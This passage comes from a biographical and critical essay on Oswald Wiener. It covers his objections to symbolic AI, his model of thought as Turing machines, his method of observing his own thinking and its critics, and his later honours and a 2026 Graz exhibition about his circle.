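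Wiener extended the charge to AI research in general. Peter Weibel, who had also taken part in "Art and Revolution", edited Wiener's 1990 collection *Probleme der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (*Problems of Artificial Intelligence*) for the Berlin publisher Merve. The magazine Mediamatic published a detailed and rather impatient review of what is almost certainly this book. Its reviewer reports that, for Wiener, AI and cognitive psychology had taken their models of thought from behaviourism and so offered no account of the structures inside the black box. Wiener compared cognitive psychology to anthropology as practised by Martians, "or better yet: civil servants". He held that every psychological theory ultimately rests on someone's examination of their own mind, and that researchers should do this openly and describe what they found in the manner of a Turing machine.

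The accusation is historically too sweeping. Cognitive psychologists had rebelled against behaviourism by talking about inner representations. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, asked people to think aloud while they solved puzzles and built programs that went through similar steps. Wiener's criticism of how such programs used symbols was stronger. A medical program of the 1980s might contain the symbol "fever" and rules connecting it with other symbols, but only the doctors and programmers who wrote the rules knew what a fever feels like or does to the body. Wiener called such symbols "flat". He concluded that the program only seemed intelligent, because the understanding took place in the programmer's head.

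### Wiener as a machine with a screen

Wiener still accepted the machine model. Mediamatic presents him as a materialist for whom "consciousness" and "ego" are shorthand for mechanical processes that science can in principle explain. He described a human being as a finite automaton and saw no fundamental obstacle to reproducing human thinking in different hardware. He even agreed with the central hypothesis of the AI of his day, that thinking works by handling symbols one after another, but only for the part of thinking that people notice.

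To describe that part, he pictured himself as a machine with a screen. The screen is his consciousness, and behind it many modules exchange information. Gauges in the body register a full stomach or a mood and write symbols on the screen. Images from the eyes and from memory also appear there, where he can no longer clearly tell them apart. Whatever does not appear on the screen is unconscious. Many things may happen at once behind the screen, but he mostly experiences one thing after another. He can also use a kind of inner gesture to call up an image and change it in order to solve a problem.

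A symbol on this screen is a "handle" attached to a structure behind it, or a paused procedure that the machine can restart when necessary. Somebody who hears "cube" in conversation usually needs only the word. But if a friend asks how many edges a cube has, most people have to unfold the symbol by imagining a cube and counting. When Wiener talks, the machinery that makes images runs in the background and steers another module that finds the words. When he listens, the words work as control signals that call up structures in him and temporarily connect them. In the Vienna Group he had watched words produce reactions without knowing what happened in between, and this model is a first sketch of an answer.

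Wiener concluded that "reality is a dream regulated from within the sensorium", the apparatus of the senses. The machine produces the images in both dreaming and waking life, but in waking life the senses keep them in order. In the Graz lecture *Oswald Wiener’s reflections on the tension between dandyism, paranoia, and AI*, Dany (2026) connects Wiener's work with model autophagy, a problem in current AI. When developers train a language model on text generated by earlier models, and repeat this over several generations, the output becomes poorer and more uniform. Dany compares this to the wearer of the bio-adapter, whose desires feed only on themselves. The dream is perhaps an even closer comparison, because enough fresh material from outside can largely prevent the decline, just as the senses keep waking images in order.

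### Folding, and what cannot be seen

Wiener's most technical idea concerns creativity. The machine can examine a chain of symbols on its screen, look for similarities in it and "fold" it, which means replacing the chain with a small Turing machine that produces it. The chain 010101010101, for example, can be folded into two rules that alternate, one writing 0 and moving right, the other writing 1 and moving right. These rules can continue the chain indefinitely, so whoever finds them knows more than the original twelve symbols. Wiener considered building such machines the core of creativity, provided they also meet certain further conditions. Some condition is necessary because a machine that merely stored the chain symbol by symbol would also produce it, without anyone having understood the pattern.

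Whether a chain has a regularity depends on who is looking at it. Someone who knows the number pi will recognise the digits 14159265, which look random to anyone else. Wiener therefore wrote that regularities in the world "are structures within myself". He made the same point in a 1990 lecture on AI, quoted in the editor's introduction to Röller, when he said that he recognises a machine because it does something he himself once did.

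Wiener could not explain how anyone notices the similarity. Mediamatic reports that he admitted this happens behind the screen, where self-observation cannot reach. He noticed only a signal, which he could not trace to a source and could describe only as "similarity". He added that an organism finds its regularities "case by case". The reviewer doubted that such results had advanced research on intelligence very much, but recommended the "tedious" book to AI enthusiasts who wanted to know how poets think about their field.

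Wiener also answered an argument against AI. Turing had proved in 1936 that no machine can determine, for every Turing machine and every input, whether that machine will stop. Some philosophers and scientists inferred that the human mind must be more than a machine, because it can apparently see truths that a given machine cannot reach. The physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of this argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Wiener replied that people face the same obstacle, since he himself had no method that was certain to find the right structure in every case and could not discover regularities at will.

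This is a good reply, and the mathematics of folding supports it. No general procedure can find the shortest program for every chain of symbols, because it would have to try out shorter programs, some of which run forever, and it could not always tell which. Anybody who claims that people are exempt needs to show a person who can do it. But Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited tape. If people are finite automata, as Wiener thought, a vastly larger machine could in principle predict them completely, and the dandy would be unpredictable only because nobody could ever build it.

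Wiener and Penrose had both written for *The Universal Turing Machine* (1988), a collection edited by Rolf Herken to mark fifty years of Turing's idea. Most of its twenty-eight essays came from mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, while Wiener was a former poet without a degree. The title of his chapter, "Form and content in thinking Turing Machines", refers to the two things he wanted AI to keep together, the symbols a program manipulates and the structures that give them meaning.

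Wiener also offered his own alternative to Turing's test. If somebody showed him a machine that recognisably worked through the processes he found in his own introspection, he would "simply learn to live with the view that it thinks as I do". He expected conviction rather than proof. Comparing these processes is the right approach, but the test has a serious weakness. By Wiener's own account, the decisive step in thinking is never accessible to introspection, so he could compare the machine with himself only in the less important steps.

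Wiener kept to this position for the rest of his life. In 2014 he told Dany that processes with several levels in a human being take place on a single level in a computer, that of the sign. He said that a person who has understood a harmonic vibration can express it in a formula and derive everything else from that, while a computer needs no formula because it can reach the same result by making and testing a vast number of guesses. He called this "surface technology", said that machines could not understand, and admitted that nobody could predict what would happen if it continued to develop. Language models have since learned to derive and explain such formulas, so the lack of a formula no longer separates machines from people. The models' answers alone cannot show whether they do this by unfolding symbols, as Wiener believed he did.

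### Evo Präkogler and two prizes

In the same year as the essays on AI, the Munich publisher Matthes & Seitz brought out *Nicht schon wieder ...!* (*Not again ...!*). The subtitle presents it as a file found on a floppy disk, and the title page names Evo Präkogler, a pseudonym of Wiener's, as its editor. The surname is probably a pun on "precognition" and Kogler, an ordinary Austrian name. Some lists of Wiener's works describe the book as essays, but ORF and Röller call it a novel. ORF summarises it as a story in which the boundary between human and artificial existence blurs. Makowsky calls Präkogler Wiener's alter ego and says that both want to find out how a "Turing brain" works.

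By then Austria had begun to honour him, with the City of Vienna's literature prize in 1987 and the Grand Austrian State Prize for Literature in 1989 (also recorded in *Oswald Wiener*, in the basis wien archive database). Röller remarks that the public enemy of the 1960s had become the nation's poster boy. ORF connects the State Prize with Wiener's fascination with machines and artificial intelligence. But the Präkogler novel had not yet appeared in 1989, so the only one of his novels the jury can have had in mind was *the improvement of central europe*, which he had finished after his weeks in custody.

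## Düsseldorf and the observation of one's own thinking, 1992–2021

### A professor without a degree

In 1992 the Kunstakademie Düsseldorf, an art school, appointed Wiener professor of aesthetics, a post he held until 2004. Huber reports that Wiener had students draw knots blindfolded, an exercise that presumably dates from these years. To draw even a simple overhand knot, the student has to make the line cross itself several times and break it off wherever one strand passes under another, without seeing where the earlier crossings are. He must keep the knot in mind in some other way and can notice how he does it, perhaps as a picture or only as a feeling for the next movement of the hand.

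Huber adds that AI image generators also draw knots poorly because they lack spatial imagination. Drawing knots is a poor test for telling people from machines, since the next generator may draw them perfectly. The comparison also misses the purpose of the exercise, which was for the students to learn something about themselves.

Wiener did not think much of contemporary art. He told Dany in 2014 that it was degenerating into a business of mystification, and that its last value was to capture attention of any kind. He included the Viennese Actionists in this, although they were his friends. A provocation loses its effect with use, so the next artist always has to go further. Wiener said his only remaining values were curiosity and the possibility of knowledge, which he admitted were out of date.

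### Turing machines by hand

His main theoretical essays appeared in 1996 as *Schriften zur Erkenntnistheorie* (*Writings on the Theory of Knowledge*). Makowsky dates the book to 1995, but Wiener's CV gives 1996. Rolf Herken, who had edited the 1988 collection on Turing machines, wrote the preface and praised Wiener for combining automata theory with evidence from introspection.

Eder and Raab (2015), in *Selbstbeobachtung* (*Self-Observation*), treat these essays as a distinct stage of Wiener's theory. At this stage he defined a structure as a Turing machine that either generates a chain of symbols or accepts one, meaning that it recognises the chain as fitting its rules. By this definition, someone who knows a tune has a small internal machine that can produce the tune and detect a wrong note in it.

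Two years later Wiener published a textbook, *Eine elementare Einführung in die Theorie der Turing-Maschinen* (*An Elementary Introduction to the Theory of Turing Machines*), with the computer scientists Manuel Bonik and Robert Hödicke. Makowsky was delighted with it. He called it competent and, in a dig at Douglas Hofstadter's bestseller *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was glad that it did without Escher's drawings and Bach's fugues. He thought Hofstadter, Penrose and the physicist David Deutsch could all learn from it.

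Makowsky admits that programming a Turing machine is fiddly and has little practical use, and that computer science students do as little of it as they can. But the book takes the reader through it slowly, with pencil and paper. For Wiener this was also training in introspection, because a person who carries out a machine's steps by hand can observe himself following rules.

Makowsky found the software, which came on a diskette, very disappointing. It would not help beginners, though readers who had already mastered Turing machines could use it as a "fitness room".

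### How to watch oneself think

Psychologists had tried something similar at the University of Würzburg in the early twentieth century. They gave a trained person, usually a colleague, a task and a word. Asked to name the larger class that "cat" belongs to, for example, the person might answer "animal" and then describe what had gone on in his mind. Wiener objected that such tasks hardly require any thinking, because the answer simply comes. The psychologist Otto Selz had made the same criticism a century earlier, but he remained marginal.

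Wiener's method therefore begins with a problem that takes effort to solve. Suppose somebody paints the outside of a wooden cube and saws it into twenty-seven equal cubes, three along each edge. How many of them have paint on exactly two sides? The answer is twelve, one in the middle of each edge, but most people have to work it out.

While they do so, they should concentrate on the problem and leave self-observation at the edge of their attention. Raab, who wrote the introduction to *Selbstbeobachtung*, advises observers not to strain for it, only to keep it in mind. He says they should play dumb and feel like beginners, never like experts, and that the less they try to collect results, the more likely they are to catch something interesting. He suspects this is one reason trained psychologists often find the method difficult. The method also takes long practice and is poorly suited to scheduled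 laboratory sessions.

The observer then asks how the thinking went. One person may have pictured a red cube because he once owned a red toy brick. This is a "content", and it is of little use to anyone else. But he may also have noticed that he counted the edges in groups of four, first round the top, then round the bottom, then the uprights, and that he never looked at the back of the cube but assumed it was like the front. These are formal features, which concern the course of the thinking and might occur in anybody who solves the problem.

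In a short text that the Heinz von Foerster Gesellschaft printed for his 2008 lecture, Wiener explained that he preferred them because observers who look for features they may reasonably consider general can discuss their findings with one another. He even thought that measuring instruments were in sight. In the example, a second person can attempt the same problem and report whether the edges also came to her in fours. If not, the two can look for a problem that would bring out the difference.

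From 2009 to 2011 Wiener's circle held three symposia in the Styrian town of Mürzzuschlag, and the 2015 volume is based on these meetings. Members of the circle observed themselves folding paper, calculating in an unfamiliar number system, trying to recall a half-remembered tune and reciting a poem by Paul Celan. Wiener and Michael Schwarz added a set of problems to the volume for readers to try.

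Observing his own thinking changed Wiener's theory. Around 1990 he had pictured his consciousness as a screen on which images appear, but by 2000 he had reluctantly concluded that there are no inner images, at least in the usual sense of the word. People who imagine a zebra usually cannot count its stripes, as they could in a photograph. He therefore rejected the American psychologist Stephen Kosslyn's theory that mental images work rather like pictures. Wiener's group came to think of imagining more as a kind of movement that a person prepares but does not carry out. This made it hard to write reports of what they observed, since everyday language mostly describes how things look, sound and feel.

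If there is no picture, a thinker must be noticing something else, which Wiener in his late work seems to call a "Weiser", literally a "pointer". He devoted the first of two long glossary entries in the 2015 volume to the term. Judging by the name, a Weiser is a slight sign that points to a structure without depicting it and lets the thinker keep working with that structure. An example would be the bare sense, in the cube problem, that the back is like the front. The idea probably grew out of his earlier view of symbols as "handles", and Mediamatic had already described "signposts" in his model of the mind.

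### Can anybody trust the reports?

The objections to this kind of psychology are old. In the nineteenth century the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued that a thinker cannot split in two, with one half reasoning while the other watches. Wilhelm Wundt, the founder of experimental psychology, thought the Würzburg experiments worthless because nobody could concentrate on a hard question and observe himself at the same time. John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, wanted to exclude consciousness from science.

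Wiener replied in 2008 that these critics had thought it beneath them to try self-observation. He said they had taken the unfortunate word literally and refuted the idea of a self that observes itself. He added that what people observe always depends on what they are looking for, and that this is no more of a problem for introspection than for any other kind of observation.

This is unfair to Wundt, who used a limited form of introspection in his own laboratory. But it answers Comte fairly well, because somebody who notices that the edges came in fours only has to remember what he did a moment ago and does not need a second self.

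But his memory may be wrong, and he may never have noticed what led him to the answer. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made this the standard objection in 1977. Jäkel and Schreiber (2013), in *Introspection in Problem Solving*, go through one of their best examples, an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to reach both at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. If people were stuck, the experimenter walked past and brushed against a cord, apparently by accident, and set it swinging.

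Of the sixty-one people, twenty-four found the solution without this hint, twenty-three found it shortly after it was given, and fourteen never did. Only seven of the twenty-three mentioned the swinging cord when Maier asked how they had solved the problem. Many of the others said the solution had come to them as a whole.

Jäkel and Schreiber answer that Maier questioned people only casually and afterwards, so his subjects may have noticed the cord and forgotten it. A report can be reliable about what it contains even if it leaves a lot out. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had already argued in 1980 that reports are good evidence if psychologists collect them carefully, above all by asking people to think aloud as they work. Jäkel and Schreiber also looked at fourteen cognitive science textbooks and found that almost all that mentioned introspection dismissed it, usually without serious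 argument. Schreiber was hardly neutral, since he later wrote the chapter on paper folding in *Selbstbeobachtung*.

This defence helps Wiener less than it seems to. A person who thinks aloud only says what is already going through his mind, while Wiener's observers also examine, sort and describe their thoughts. Jäkel and Schreiber concede that this extra work may distort the report and even disturb the thinking.

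Comparing observers does not solve the problem either. The sixteen people who failed to mention the cord could all have agreed about what had helped them and still been wrong. Agreement is even weaker evidence among people who learned to observe from the same teacher. Raab says that better terms improve observation and better observation leads to better terms, but a mistaken term could spread through a group in the same way.

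Wiener's best defence is that he claimed only that self-observation could help psychologists form hypotheses, which can come from anywhere as long as somebody tests them afterwards. His reply therefore justifies introspection as a source of ideas, but it does not show that the reports are true. To show that, his group would have needed experiments that did not depend on their own reports. Raab acknowledges that academic psychology never took up much of the theory. He blames the profession's behaviourist habits, but the shortage of such experiments was also a good reason for psychologists to hold back.

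### Why he kept the two apart

Wiener's definition of a structure as a Turing machine turned out to be too rigid. Raab explains that human thinking does not run smoothly like a program. People jump from one thought to another, learn things over long periods without noticing, and see the same object under different aspects at different times. They also keep a general sense of where they are in a problem, which Wiener's group called orientation. Nobody can observe orientation directly, so the group had to infer it from its effects.

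At the end of his life Wiener therefore said that he wanted to contrast introspection with automata theory, not synthesize them. He would ask which relationships found in introspection one can understand fairly well as those of a formal system, what "fairly well" would mean, and how much of real thinking the formal system leaves out. The publisher of the volume by Schwarz and colleagues quotes this statement.

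The advantage is easiest to see with a simple pattern, such as a chain of alternating 0s and 1s. The small Turing machine that continues the chain describes very well what a person can do once he has seen the pattern, but not the moment he notices it or his vague sense, just before, that something is repeating. If Wiener had claimed that every thought is such a machine, he would have had to ignore this difference or explain it away. Because he kept the two descriptions separate, he could investigate each mismatch.

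None of this proves that machines cannot think. A Turing machine can also imitate jumps and changes of aspect if someone finds a procedure for them. Raab writes that the only obvious proof of the theory would be to rebuild what it describes in a material other than living tissue.

### Piaget against the AI laboratories

In the 2008 text Wiener judged the AI of his day using the ideas of Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who studied how children's thinking develops. Piaget called the intelligence of babies sensorimotor. A baby who pulls a blanket towards her to get the toy lying on it solves a problem only by perceiving and acting. Later, children learn to sort, count and rearrange real things in their heads. Formal intelligence comes after that. A twelve-year-old who wants to know what makes a pendulum swing faster can list the possible causes, such as the weight and the length of the string,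 and vary one at a time.

Logic-based AI starts from formal logic, giving a program facts and rules of inference. Wiener objected that logical operations have meaning only if they rest on the concrete operations that prepared them and gave them content. He also rejected distributed networks, which store what they have learned in the strengths of many connections rather than keeping each fact in a single place, but he gave no separate argument against them.

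Wiener thought other researchers were making the opposite mistake by trying to get formal intelligence out of sensorimotor means. One was Rodney Brooks, who built robots that responded directly to their sensors without an inner model of the world. Others used Bayesian methods, which calculate how probable something is given new evidence. Wiener did not consider such work worthless. Several mechanisms might perform equally well at first, but he expected a great future only for those that researchers could readily develop into formal intelligence. He thought researchers would identify these through self-observation.

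Wiener backed the wrong side, since today's language models descend from the distributed networks. They learn by estimating the probability of each next word from the words before it. They have also learned to write mathematical proofs, which hardly fits Wiener's picture of a computer that replaces insight with enormous numbers of trials. Adding up pairs of odd numbers, however many, can't prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even, because the proof requires a general argument. A machine may find that argument by trying out a great many ideas, as mathematicians also do.

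Such abilities are consistent with what he had told Dany in 2014, when he denied that machines could understand but accepted that they could reach the same results by other means. He said they might become faster than people and perhaps even funnier, but they would only seem funny.

But because Wiener had conceded that machines could match people's results, no result could prove him wrong. Settling the matter would require comparing how a machine arrives at a proof with a good account of how people understand one. By 2015 Wiener had worked on such an account for almost forty years, and Raab still called it provisional.

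The prospect made Wiener uneasy. He said that consciousness and meaning had perhaps been necessary only for one era in the evolution of the universe, and that one could easily imagine a time when human beings were no longer needed. He mentioned Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that machines would soon take over. When Dany doubted that things looked so good for machines, Wiener said he doubted it too.

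He had not always found the idea disturbing. Raab writes that the early Wiener, as a "cybernetician", had wanted technology to replace human beings, and only later became more sober. If that is right, the bio-adapter was less purely satirical than Wiener made it sound in old age.

### Honours, a last book and an exhibition

Austria continued to honour Wiener after he moved to Düsseldorf. He received the Grillparzer prize in 1992 according to the basis wien database, or in 1993 according to other lists. The University of Klagenfurt gave him an honorary doctorate in 1995. In 2006 he won the manuskripte prize, named after the Graz journal that first printed his novel.

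Wiener died in Styria on 18 November 2021. *Oswald Wiener's Theory of Thought* appeared in 2023 with three conversations and four essays. In it, Wiener and colleagues trace his path from literature through machines to the psychology of thinking. His last major essay, "Cybernetics and Ghosts", shares its title with a 1967 lecture in which the novelist Italo Calvino asked whether a machine could write literature. Wiener had told Dany that a ghost, to him, was something people are at a loss to explain, and that almost any psychologist was still at a loss to explain consciousness.

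The neurologist Antonio Damasio and the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach warmly recommended the book. Bach placed Wiener in a parallel universe where computer scientists are philosophers of mind and psychology did not end after Piaget. The publisher chose to print these comments, so they are weak evidence of how the profession as a whole received the theory.

From 20 May to 6 September 2026, the Halle für Kunst Steiermark in Graz showed "A.rtificial I.ntrospection O", an exhibition about Wiener and his circle. The O stands for Oswald. According to Studio International, the exhibition combined works by Lassnig, Roth, Pichler, Export and others with long display cases of facsimiles, letters and magazine articles. The bio-adapter manuscript of 1967 hung on a wall. The magazine's reviewer found the exhibition timely and welcome. Huber thought that the many documents without commentary made it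 difficult for newcomers, and that others should also try to introduce people to Wiener's world.

Visitors could also hear Wiener himself in a twenty-minute film, which Halle für Kunst's *Axel Stockburger* describes. The artist Stockburger made it from an interview of 10 October 2020, five days after Wiener's eighty-fifth birthday. In the film, Wiener talks about cybernetics, the Turing machine and his novel, and is critical of himself.
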